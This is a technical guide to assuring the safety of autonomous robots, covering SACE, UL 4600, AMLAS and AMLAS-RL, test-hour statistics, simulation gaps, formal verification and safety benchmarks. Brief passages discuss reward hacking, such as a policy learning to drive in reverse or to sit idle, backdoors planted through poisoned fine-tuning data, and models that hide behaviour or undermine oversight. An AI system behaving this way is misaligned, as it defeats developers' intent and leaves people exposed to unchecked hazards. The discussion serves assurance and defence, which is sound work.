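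A new project should start with the newer version of the objectives, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), which the club published on 2 February 2024 with the same stated aim and scope. This version is easy to miss because the club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page still presents the older SCSC-153B, and the July 2026 edition of SACE still recommends SCSC-153B.

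### How the three compare

| | SACE 1.1 | UL 4600, third edition | SCSC-153B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One autonomous system, from concept to verification before deployment | Autonomous vehicles, alone or in teams, throughout their life; excludes the effectiveness of human supervision | Individual autonomous systems, down to trained models and their hardware |
| Prescriptiveness | Required activities and records, with a free choice of techniques | Required topics, with a free choice of technology and design process | Objectives with optional examples |
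| Price | Free | Free to view online after registration | Free |
| What an assessor can check | Whether each record exists and supports its claim | Whether the safety case addresses each prompt | Whether there is evidence for each objective, or a reason for limiting it |
| Record of use | Fuller case studies still planned | Used for automated driving | Applied to several projects, but not "proven through use" |

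The documents fill some of each other's gaps. UL 4600 covers operation after deployment and teams of vehicles, which SACE leaves out, and SCSC-153B also covers the trained components. SACE gives the clearest order of work, so a team could follow its stages and use the prompts in UL 4600 to look for omissions, without claiming conformance to UL 4600.

Price should hardly affect the choice. A downloadable copy of UL 4600 costs 766.10 euros from the German standards body DIN, much less than the engineering time needed to work through its 291 pages. Licences may matter more to consultants and industry groups, because anyone may adapt and republish SCSC-153B if they credit the club, but SACE's licence doesn't allow sharing altered versions.

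There is little record of the guidance being used, especially for robots. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) shows that engineers are applying UL 4600 to road vehicles, the main use it was written for. The club used its experience on projects to clarify one objective and remove another, which is evidence that people can work with the document. Neither example shows that the guidance prevents accidents.

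### Whether SACE has objective criteria

UL 4600 and SCSC-153B leave much of the compliance decision to judgement. An assessor can objectively check whether a safety case has a section on sensor errors, but must judge whether that section is good enough.

SACE is only somewhat more objective. It uses "shall" for required elements and specifies the records that each stage must produce, so an assessor can reject a safety case that has no analysis of operation outside the domain. Its argument patterns also show which claim each record must support. But the claims depend on words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "adequate". One assessor might accept 500 simulated encounters at blind corners while another might demand 50,000, and both could use the text to justify their decision.

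SACE also has no equivalent of a performance level that links greater risk to stricter evidence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a different organisation may need to review the design of a high-risk system, while the designers' coworkers may be able to review a low-risk one. They don't say where high risk begins. This flexibility is hard to avoid because the guidance covers everything from insulin pumps to excavators, and one threshold couldn't suit them all.

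Developers can partly make up for this by agreeing their own criteria with the assessor before testing. For the parcel robot, they might agree that the planner may choose a dangerous waiting place at most once in 10,000 waits. About 30,000 independent simulated waits without a dangerous choice would then support the claim that the planner meets this limit with 95% confidence, provided the simulator represents the building well. The limit is still a judgement, and the engineers who propose it are not the people who would be hurt if it were too lenient. SACE recommends documenting and communicating the basis for accepting a risk, which here should include telling the students and staff who use the corridors.

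## Guidance for assuring the learned component

SACE relies on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the trained parts of a robot. For example, if the parcel robot's planner must keep escape routes clear, AMLAS covers how the developers turn that requirement into data, training and tests. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages that follow the usual order of machine learning projects. Developers carry out the stages while they build the model, and finish each one by filling in a GSN argument pattern.

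### From a safety requirement to a working model

The paper's running example is a model that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

| Stage | What the developers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Give the component safety requirements that don't depend on the technology | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements for a model | Score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, in all listed conditions |
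| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Remove German signs that don't appear on British roads |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, log the design choices and select one | Weigh missed signs against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on difficult, unseen cases | Add foggy, dark images of partly hidden signs |
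| 6. Deployment | Check that the model still works inside the real system, and monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

The translation in Stage 2 needs care because mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and location errors in one score, so a model could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all the original requirements. One requirement allows false detections in just under 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that could mean nearly 18 false stop-sign detections a minute. The car is safe only if its decision software waits for matching detections in several frames, and AMLAS doesn't assure that software.

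In Stage 3, developers check the data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Completeness takes the most work. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which gives 1,728 combinations. Developers need images of every combination that could really occur. Verification data is meant to find failures, so it doesn't have to be balanced or complete, and it should contain an unusually large share of hard cases.

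Following this guidance takes time. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) describes the first complete use of AMLAS by people outside the original team, on SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's safety case has 34 documents and other records, and the project took about two years.

Deployment can also reveal hazards that earlier stages missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design. The team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

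### Why learned action fits less well

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where each example has a correct label, such as whether a photograph contains a stop sign. A parcel robot in a crowded corridor usually has no single correct wheel speed, so nobody can label each moment and count the policy's mistakes.

A policy's actions also change the inputs it receives next. If the robot turns too early, it faces a situation that might never have arisen otherwise. A fixed data set can't contain all the situations that a future policy will create.

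The early stages of AMLAS still work for reinforcement learning. Paterson and colleagues describe applying it to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The difficult part was deciding what counts as an unsafe treatment and how the model could contribute to one, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work on this together. But Paterson and colleagues also say that AMLAS needs further adaptation for several techniques, including reinforcement learning.

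### What AMLAS-RL changes

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The six stages remain, and the largest change is in Stage 3, where three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan describes how the policy will learn, including the choice of simulator and when each attempt ends. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the result. An independent team writes the verification plan, a plan for finding failures that the developers don't see while they build the policy.

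The four data criteria now apply mostly to the simulator. Accuracy means that simulated wheels and brakes behave like real ones, and completeness means that the simulator covers the operating domain. Relevance means that the policy receives the same kind of sensor readings in simulation as on the robot. Balance depends on how the training plan guides exploration. A parcel robot that trains mostly in empty corridors will have little experience of crowds, even if the simulator can produce them.

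In Stage 4, the developers record the reward function in the development log, along with any separate cost function for safety violations. Imrie and colleagues admit that the reward function complicates the order of work. It influences which situations the policy explores, so choosing it in Stage 4 can undermine the data requirements from Stage 3.

Assessors also judge sequences of behaviour more than single outputs. A parcel robot facing a pedestrian could reasonably move left or right. If it switches direction every half second, each movement may look acceptable on its own, but the pedestrian does not know which way to go. AMLAS-RL therefore extends the Stage 6 log of erroneous behaviour to cover the steps that led to a failure.

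### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones, which could represent areas where radiation damages the cargo. The vehicle has 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and the policy uses them to set the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

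The team set three safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The published wording of the collision requirement is unclear, but the model check uses this limit. These are loose targets for a demonstration. A parcel robot that made 20 deliveries a day could collide twice a day and still meet the collision limit.

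The reward at each step is:

*R* = *β*(*D*_before − *D*_after) − penalty

*D* is the distance to the goal and *β* is a constant. The penalty is 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The published formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The low collision rate suggests that the error is in the paper, not the software. An assessor should look for this kind of error by comparing the log with the code.

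Without discounting, this reward's progress terms add up to *β* times the total distance gained, however long the journey takes. A collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The 21st step in a zone breaks the safety requirement but carries no larger penalty than the first. The reward has no term for energy use.

### Reward hacking

A policy can earn a high reward through behaviour its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo. The reward above would not discourage this.

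The same reward could favour doing nothing. Suppose *β* is 1 and the goal is 2 metres away, so that driving there earns 2 for progress. At the rates measured in the team's internal tests, a mission would lose on average about 1.6 for time in unsafe zones and 0.8 for collisions, leaving a total of about −0.4. A vehicle that parked outside the zones would score 0. With *β* at 10, driving would score about 17.6. *β*, which looks like a minor training setting, can therefore determine whether the robot learns to do its job.

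Reward hacking is a particular problem for assurance because the training score doesn't reveal it. The score measures how well the policy satisfies the reward, and the fault is in the reward. Imrie and colleagues accept the reward as a sign of whether the policy is learning, but want verification to use measurements specific to the hazard. For the parcel robot, these could include how closely it follows people and how long it blocks doors, whether or not the reward includes them.

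People still have to think of what to measure. A team that never considered that the robot could reverse might not record its direction of travel, so watching replays of ordinary, successful missions is also worthwhile.

### The test results

The developers trained the policy for 500 attempts, placing every object at random each time. An attempt could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply would allow, so that the policy could explore more. The developers then ran 1,000 internal trials and passed the policy to the verification team. That team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from another 5,000 trials.

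| | Requirement | Internal trials | General verification | Start near obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy meets its requirements in general but fails two of them near the obstacle: it reaches the goal too rarely and spends too long in unsafe zones. They advise going back to Stage 3 to reconsider the three plans. Reworking the policy is right, but the numbers support that decision less clearly than the paper suggests.

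For 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, so the internal tests don't establish that the policy reaches the 60% target. The result near the obstacle doesn't establish that the policy misses the target there, because the interval runs from about 51% to 64%. If the true success rate were 60.4%, the team would need about 57,000 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%. It would be better to spend that time training a policy that exceeds the target by a wide margin.

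The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in the unsafe zones, but the results are averages. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16 even though one mission in five far exceeded the limit. An average of 15.94 therefore can't show that the policy meets the requirement. The strongest reason to reject the policy is the average of 23.48, which is only possible if at least one mission exceeded 20 steps. The team should have counted the missions that went over the limit, which would have taken no extra trials.

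The collision results are better. The interval is about 4% to 8% in the general verification trials, well below the limit, but about 5% to 12% near the obstacle, so the collision rate there might exceed the limit. The internal figure has a smaller problem. 7.56% of 1,000 trials is 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of trials must be wrong.

The table doesn't show how often the vehicle ran out of energy, but it must have done so in about 32% of the internal trials, because each one ended at the goal, in a collision or with an empty battery. Successful missions had 161 units left on average, so they took only about 89 steps. The stranded vehicles had nearly three times as long and still didn't arrive, so many of them probably got stuck or circled. A delivery robot that did this could block a corridor, and none of the three requirements covers where it stops.

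### What the model check adds

For the model check, the verification team described each moment only by the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It used the 5,000 trials to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one combination of these values to another. The program PRISM then calculated the probability of each outcome.

The model came from trials of the same policy in the same simulator, so this is not independent confirmation. If the simulated wheels grip better than real ones, the model has the same error. The model also omits the vehicle's direction, so a vehicle 0.3 metres from the obstacle gets the same probabilities whether it is driving towards the obstacle or away from it. The calculation was exact only for this simplified vehicle.

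The published formulas also swap two labels. The paper uses state 2 for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but its formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions and rarely reach the goal. The results table has the outcomes the right way round, so the mistake is probably confined to the text. Even so, a formal proof of a mislabelled requirement would be worthless, and the program that checks it can't detect the mislabelling.

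A model like this is more useful for exploring the policy's behaviour. The team could use it to estimate how often the vehicle recovers after entering a zone with 50 units of energy left, without running new trials for that situation. Imrie and colleagues suggest such a check might reveal, for example, that a policy tends to stay close to objects on certain routes.

Despite these faults, the targeted trials, which were designed to find failures, showed how long the vehicle would stay in the zones when it started near the obstacle. The internal average had not shown this. But reporting the failure also reveals part of the test plan to the developers. If they respond by adding many training attempts that start near the obstacle, the same 250 trials will no longer be a fair test. The verification team would then need a new difficult arrangement, such as an obstacle right beside the goal.

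### A safety case written afterwards

Many developers consider assurance only after they have a working policy. Sivakumar wrote a safety case for such a system, a small research model car called the Quanser QCar. Other researchers had already trained it by reinforcement learning to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approached at 0.3 to 1.5 metres per second, some driving cautiously and others aggressively.

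Sivakumar applied only the AMLAS stages on scoping, requirements and deployment, reasoning that the model was already complete. This work produced three GSN arguments and 10 documents and other records. It left out the stages on data, learning and verification, from which an assessor would normally learn what the policy had experienced, what its reward encouraged, and how an independent team had tried to make it fail.

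The evidence is thin as a result. One requirement is for the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. The safety case supports it with four scenarios from the original researchers' paper, in which every car crossed safely. If each scenario were one independent run, four successes would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 47%. Supporting 96% at the same confidence would take 74 runs without a collision. The thesis also describes these results as both simulation and hardware implementation, so an assessor would first have to establish which they were.

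Another requirement is that the car "perform as expected" in every situation it may encounter at the junction, which no finite set of tests could confirm. AMLAS's stop-sign example handles robustness better because it lists conditions and ranges that testers can check.

Sivakumar concludes that AMLAS can serve as a foundation for systems that already exist. That is true of the paperwork, and late requirements are better than none. But a team with an existing system should still verify it, since an independent team can test a finished policy almost as easily as a new one. The training history is much harder to recover, and if nobody kept the reward function, the developers may have to retrain the policy.

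### Physical robots

Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their delivery example with a physical robot, possibly a Husky, a wheeled research vehicle. They would train it in simulation first, so they would also have to produce evidence that the simulator is close enough to reality.

In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe the same York group's work with a physical robot arm that handles objects in a mock glovebox, the sealed enclosure that nuclear workers use for radioactive material. The team built a copy of the setup in a simulator. For the physical tests, they used 3D-printed fuel pellets and a makeshift glass wall that could confuse the arm's cameras. The safety requirements include putting objects in the right place and not damaging the glovebox. They are based on the assumption that someone has untangled the objects before the arm picks them up.

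The team applied AMLAS to the arm's training and deployment, and found that the simulator needed its own assurance argument that its physics were accurate and that it was similar enough to the real glovebox. The account gives no success or failure rates, and the team still planned to apply AMLAS more fully. The University of York describes the work as support for a future safety case. AMLAS-RL therefore has a worked example in simulation and early experience on real hardware, but no published trials showing that a physical robot met its requirements.

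### A model from an outside supplier

A developer who buys a vision-language-action model can't follow AMLAS in full. Li and colleagues explain that makers of these models first train them on huge collections of internet images and text, then fine-tune them to copy recorded robot demonstrations. The buyer may see none of this data. *RoboAlign* (2026) warns that training on unsafe movements can bias a model towards producing more of them, and that it is hard to find out afterwards what a model was trained on.

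AMLAS allows developers to reuse existing models. In the stop-sign example, they may start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, because they can argue that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. Someone who buys a model to fold laundry can't make that argument without knowing what scenes the supplier used to train it. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not generative models such as large language models.

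Much of the method is still useful. The laundry developer can define requirements as usual and apply the data criteria to any demonstrations used for fine-tuning. Those demonstrations need to include towels that slip from the gripper as well as perfect folds, because an arm trained only on successes has no example of how to recover. The developer should also watch whole folding sessions, as AMLAS-RL recommends. The model learns from recorded answers, much like a supervised model, but it acts like a policy, so a slightly bad grip can lead to a much worse position ten seconds later.

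Independent verification is harder because, although developers normally keep verification data out of training, the buyer can't know whether the supplier's training data includes a public test set. Filming new scenes in the building where the arm will work, and never publishing them, largely avoids this problem but doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. Li and colleagues describe attacks that hide malicious behaviour in a model through poisoned fine-tuning data, and ordinary laundry tests are unlikely to include whatever triggers that behaviour.

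*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses AMLAS only for models trained for a specific purpose. It proposes a separate argument for general-purpose models, which developers create without a particular final system in mind. The evidence for that argument comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Both arguments form part of a safety case for the whole system. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) applies this approach to factory vehicles and humanoid robots.

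A fine-tuned laundry model seems to need both arguments, but the one for general-purpose models is much less developed. Habli and colleagues call the existing templates preliminary, and their examples concern models that hide their behaviour or undermine oversight. Those are serious risks, but a template about them won't do much to help assess whether a robot arm will close its gripper on someone's fingers.

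Better information from suppliers would help. Practitioners quoted in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on software supply chains, wanted to know what information went into a model, for instance through an AI bill of materials, which lists what its makers used to build it. A robot developer could ask for this list and any safety test results before signing a contract. Even a complete list wouldn't show how the model behaves when a child's hand is in the laundry basket, so the developer would still have to test that case, preferably with a dummy hand, and limit the gripper's force in hardware.

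## Checking whether the needed evidence can be obtained

Developers should estimate how much evidence a safety claim needs before committing to a method or a design. Otherwise they can discover a year later that nobody can collect it. The estimate takes only a few lines of arithmetic. For example, the claim "The planner chooses a dangerous waiting place at most once in 10,000 waits" needs about 30,000 simulated waits, which a computer might run overnight. The claim "The learned person detector fails dangerously at most once in a million hours" needs more hours of operation than most robot companies will run in their first few years.

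### The rule for failure-free tests

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*pT*). A robot with a failure rate of *p* or worse should have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test by luck, so:

e^(−*pT*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *T* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

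*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule from an example in the car standard ISO 21448. The rule works equally well for kilometres, deliveries or encounters with people.

The upper limit for PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so a test at that limit needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would need about four years. The supplier of a laser scanner can avoid this wait by adding up the failure rates of its parts, but the developers of a neural network can't.

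Testing would take even longer for cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at RAND. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than about one death per 100 million miles, its makers would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

The test is also hard to pass. A robot that only just meets the limit will average three failures in 3 million hours, so it would fail 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If a failure happens in the last week, the developers can't extend the test, because that would give a dangerous robot extra chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues say that, depending on how severe the failure could be, the developers must modify the system and start a new test. Developers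 could instead decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but they would then need about 4.7 million hours.

### Ways to need fewer hours

A robot needs less testing if only some of its failures injure someone. Suppose the parcel robot is allowed to cause one serious injury per million hours by failing to stop. If someone is in its way in one in ten of those failures, can't avoid the robot in one in five of those cases, and is seriously injured in half of the collisions, then one failure in 100 causes a serious injury. The robot may therefore fail to stop once in 10,000 hours, which cuts the test from 3 million hours to 30,000. The fleet could finish that in 15 days.

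ISO 21448 allows this kind of calculation, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that the probabilities can depend on the system. A detector that fails mostly in crowds will usually have someone in front of it when it fails, so the "one in ten" would be far too low. The calculation also doesn't help with a performance level, which limits dangerous failures whether or not they injure anyone.

Developers can also estimate separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the robot fails in it. If the parcel robot meets someone at a blind corner at most once every ten hours, a limit of one failure per million hours allows one failure in 100,000 such meetings. Allowing for uncertainty in both estimates, the team would need to stage about 370,000 meetings. At one a minute, that takes about 6,200 robot-hours. Staged meetings count as evidence only if they resemble real ones, and a colleague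 who knows the robot is coming walks differently from a student reading a phone.

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing the most. Suppose a robot is allowed to miss at most one person in a million encounters. A single detector would need 3 million test encounters. If a camera and a laser scanner can each trigger the stop, and they fail independently, each is allowed to miss one person in 1,000. About 3,700 test encounters for each would be enough, roughly 800 times fewer.

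*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) explains that the saving depends on that independence, and that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes data too. In the same example, to confirm from ordinary operation that the scanner misses at most one in 1,000 of the people the camera misses, the developers need about 3,000 such people. Because the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting these cases takes 3 million encounters, which cancels the saving. Developers therefore have to justify independence mainly from the design and then deliberately test likely shared causes of misses, such as glass doors.

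Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce field testing for cars. They found that each had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field testing. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, but a developer whose plan relies on one of these reductions should set aside resources to gather the evidence that justifies it.

### What simulation adds

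A thousand copies of a simulator running at ten times real speed could produce 3 million robot-hours in 300 hours. They could also test the robot with a child behind every blind corner without endangering anyone. Burton, writing about automated cars, recommends recreating unexpected events from the field in simulation and varying the conditions to find the system's limits. If a cleaner's trolley once hid a person from the parcel robot, the developers could simulate thousands of versions of the event with different trolleys, walking speeds and lighting. Burton considers real-world tests more likely to reveal problems that occur often or that emerge when all the components work together. For example, a camera slowly shaking loose would be hard to discover in a simulator if its developers had not thought of that fault.

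The 3/*p* rule applies to simulated hours too, but only for the simulated world. Suppose 1% of the robot's real encounters involve something the simulator lacks, such as a mirrored wall, and the robot fails in one in ten of those. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 1,000 encounters. A million simulated encounters without a failure would appear to support a limit of about one in 330,000, and running another million would only increase confidence in the wrong figure.

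Results from a real robot suggest that such gaps between simulation and reality can be large. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) trained policies to drive a wheeled robot to a place described in words. Without a safety shield, the simulated robot broke its safety rules in 1.3% or 2.7% of runs, depending on the controller, while the physical robot collided in 27.8% of runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the physical robot had a harder task, with no overhead picture of the room, and there were only 18 runs with the shield and apparently as many without it. Even so, the simulated rates would have been poor predictions of the physical one.

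A developer can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by repeating a sample of simulated scenarios on the real robot and comparing stopping distances, closest approaches and choices of manoeuvre. If the results disagree, the simulator is no longer a sound basis for estimating a failure rate, but it is still useful for finding failures, which can then be checked on the robot.

### What a proof can cover today

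Formal verification avoids sampling, but developers must first write the requirement in a formal language, often a temporal logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which seeks a proof, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample. Falsification may be the only option for a large policy, but failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that the policy meets the requirement.

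Corsi and colleagues say that existing verification tools work only on networks far smaller than a modern foundation model, so they split the policy in two. A large controller condenses the images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module combines these numbers with simple sensor readings, such as distances measured by laser, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 2,000 trained parameters for the indoor robot.

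The researchers verify only the small module. For example, they can check that it never drives the robot forward when the laser measures too short a distance ahead, whatever numbers the large controller sends. The tool divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the module's choice is considered safe, and the rest, where the robot relies on a runtime shield.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Verification time | Task success without shield | Task success with shield |
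|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, none of the simulated robots broke a safety rule. The physical robot had no collisions in 18 shielded runs, which by itself shows only that the collision rate is below about 15% per run, at 95% confidence. The shield also lowered the vision-language-action model's task success rate by about 12 percentage points, a larger loss than the "small performance drops" that Corsi and colleagues describe.

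The certificate is statistical. In the simulated tests, the target was 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. That 0.5% is a share of the possible inputs in the region. The robot may spend much of its time in an unusual part of the region, so it could encounter unsafe inputs more than 0.5% of the time.

The guarantee also depends on correct sensor readings. The indoor robot uses 11 laser rays across 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 0.31 metres apart at a distance of 1 metre, so a person's leg could fit between them. The proof would still be correct because it concerns the sensor readings, and the leg wouldn't appear in them. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that can't be described by a few distances, such as putting a glass too close to the edge of a table.

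Other proofs cover movement over time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier certificates, which are closely related to the control barrier functions used in runtime filters. A barrier certificate proves that a system starting in an allowed state never enters an unsafe region. Creating the original certificates took 10 to 21 minutes on four small control problems, including a pendulum. The method assumes a mathematical model of how the system moves, a bounded set of possible states, and limits on how abruptly the motion, policy and certificate can change.

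A proof is realistic for a parcel robot if a small network chooses between a few manoeuvres using a few measured distances. A team that plans to prove properties of a complete vision-language-action model should change its plan.

### Task success and safe behaviour

The buyer of a vision-language-action model usually sees its success rates on public benchmarks. These benchmarks typically count a run as successful if the objects end up in the right place, even if the arm hit the shelf hard on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescores such runs for safety without changing the tasks. It applies up to eight limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for any object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. It omits any limit that the task requires breaking, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to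 put a bottle in a wine rack.

The team tested 24 policies in simulation, 18 on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks, with three policies in both groups. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet they broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, each policy broke a limit in 38% to 56% of its *successful* runs. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its runs but ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

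A run can break a limit without injuring anyone. The simulated scenes contain no people, and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as unsafe. On one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, which may mean that the task or the limit is badly chosen. Moderate changes to the thresholds altered the ranking of policies only a little, but the percentages depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, so the problem isn't only an artefact of simulation. With so few runs, however, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 35%.

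Some dangers depend on the order of events. A robot that has handled raw meat shouldn't touch a clean bowl until someone has sanitised the gripper, even if each movement is gentle. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in temporal logic and checked seven policies on 90 simulated tasks, running each policy tested 50 times per task. They counted violations per opportunity so that a policy wouldn't look safe just because it barely moved.

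On the tabletop tasks, the more successful policies were also safer. In the kitchen, the more successful policies seemed less safe, but that comparison had only five policies and wasn't statistically significant. When Fan and colleagues compared policies on the same set of tasks, they found a weak association between higher success and greater safety. More capable policies therefore aren't necessarily more dangerous, but a success rate is a poor substitute for measuring safety.

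The length of the job also matters. Huang and colleagues found about 0.03 violations per opportunity on the shortest kitchen tasks and 0.075 on long ones. If a laundry session contained 20 opportunities, and each independently had a probability of violation equal to one of these rates, the chance of at least one violation would be 46% at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one.

Benchmarks of this kind can rule out a model or show where it might be unsafe, but they can't justify relying on it to protect people. Suppose an arm makes 30 runs an hour, breaks a limit in 18% of them, and only one violation in 1,000 could hurt someone. The arm would still cause 0.0054 dangerous events an hour, 5,400 times the limit for PL d. Extra training helps somewhat. When Fan and colleagues trained one model to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of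 90.8%. Developers who do this should test the model on hazards that weren't used in training, because it has learned the benchmark's limits.

### When evidence expires

A test result applies to one version of a policy in one setting. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) bases its reliability estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often the software will receive each kind of input. An unchanged model can therefore become less reliable when it is moved to a setting with a different mix of inputs.

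Suppose the parcel robot misjudges one encounter in 10,000 in bright corridors and one in 500 in dim ones. In a university where 1% of encounters happen in dim light, it misjudges about one in 8,400 overall. In a hospital where 40% do, it misjudges about one in 1,160. If the developers recorded the lighting during their university tests, they can calculate the hospital rate without repeating every run. They can't use those tests to calculate how often the robot misjudges hospital beds on wheels if the university had no such beds.

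HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends describing the real place of use separately from the operating domain the designers intended. For each new building, the developers could compare the two descriptions and collect new evidence where they differ.

| Evidence | After retraining | At a new site | If the policy learns in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free hours | Start again | Reuse for conditions that also occur there | Count only for the version that ran |
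| Simulation results | Run again | Run again with the new layout and people | Run again for every update |
| Proof about a small network | Redo if that network changed | Check the sensors, motion model and unsafe regions | Redo whenever that network changes |
| Assessment of an independent protective stop | Keep, but check how often the robot now needs the stop | Check floors, walking speeds and sensor coverage | Keep, and watch how often the robot needs the stop |
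| List of hazardous scenarios | Look for new behaviour | Review for new people, objects and layouts | Review regularly |

Learning in service makes the needed evidence hardest to obtain. If the fleet of 100 robots receives a new policy every week, each version runs for about 14,000 hours. Even a week with no dangerous failures supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 4,700 hours, a limit more than 200 times weaker than the target. The developers could argue that each version closely resembles the last, but they would need evidence of this, and a small change in parameters can alter behaviour in rare situations. Freezing the policy and releasing a few well-tested updates a year is much easier to defend.

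With the split design used by Corsi and colleagues, the certificate should remain valid if the developers replace the large controller but leave the small safety module unchanged. This is because the certificate describes the module's response to any input within the allowed range. The developers would still have to repeat the performance tests, because a new controller might take the robot into uncertified situations more often.

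A new obstacle can invalidate a proof even if the software hasn't changed. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only around the obstacle, and adjust or retrain the policy there if necessary. On the three problems where full retraining worked, repairing for the first new obstacle was on average 17 times faster than retraining everything. The repair still took 50 seconds to 15.5 minutes, and after five obstacles the policies' performance was 16.2% lower on average. A robot that finds a new cabinet in a corridor would have to stay away from it, or rely on its conventional stop, until the repair was finished. The method is therefore better suited to a cabinet that will stay for months than to a person walking past.

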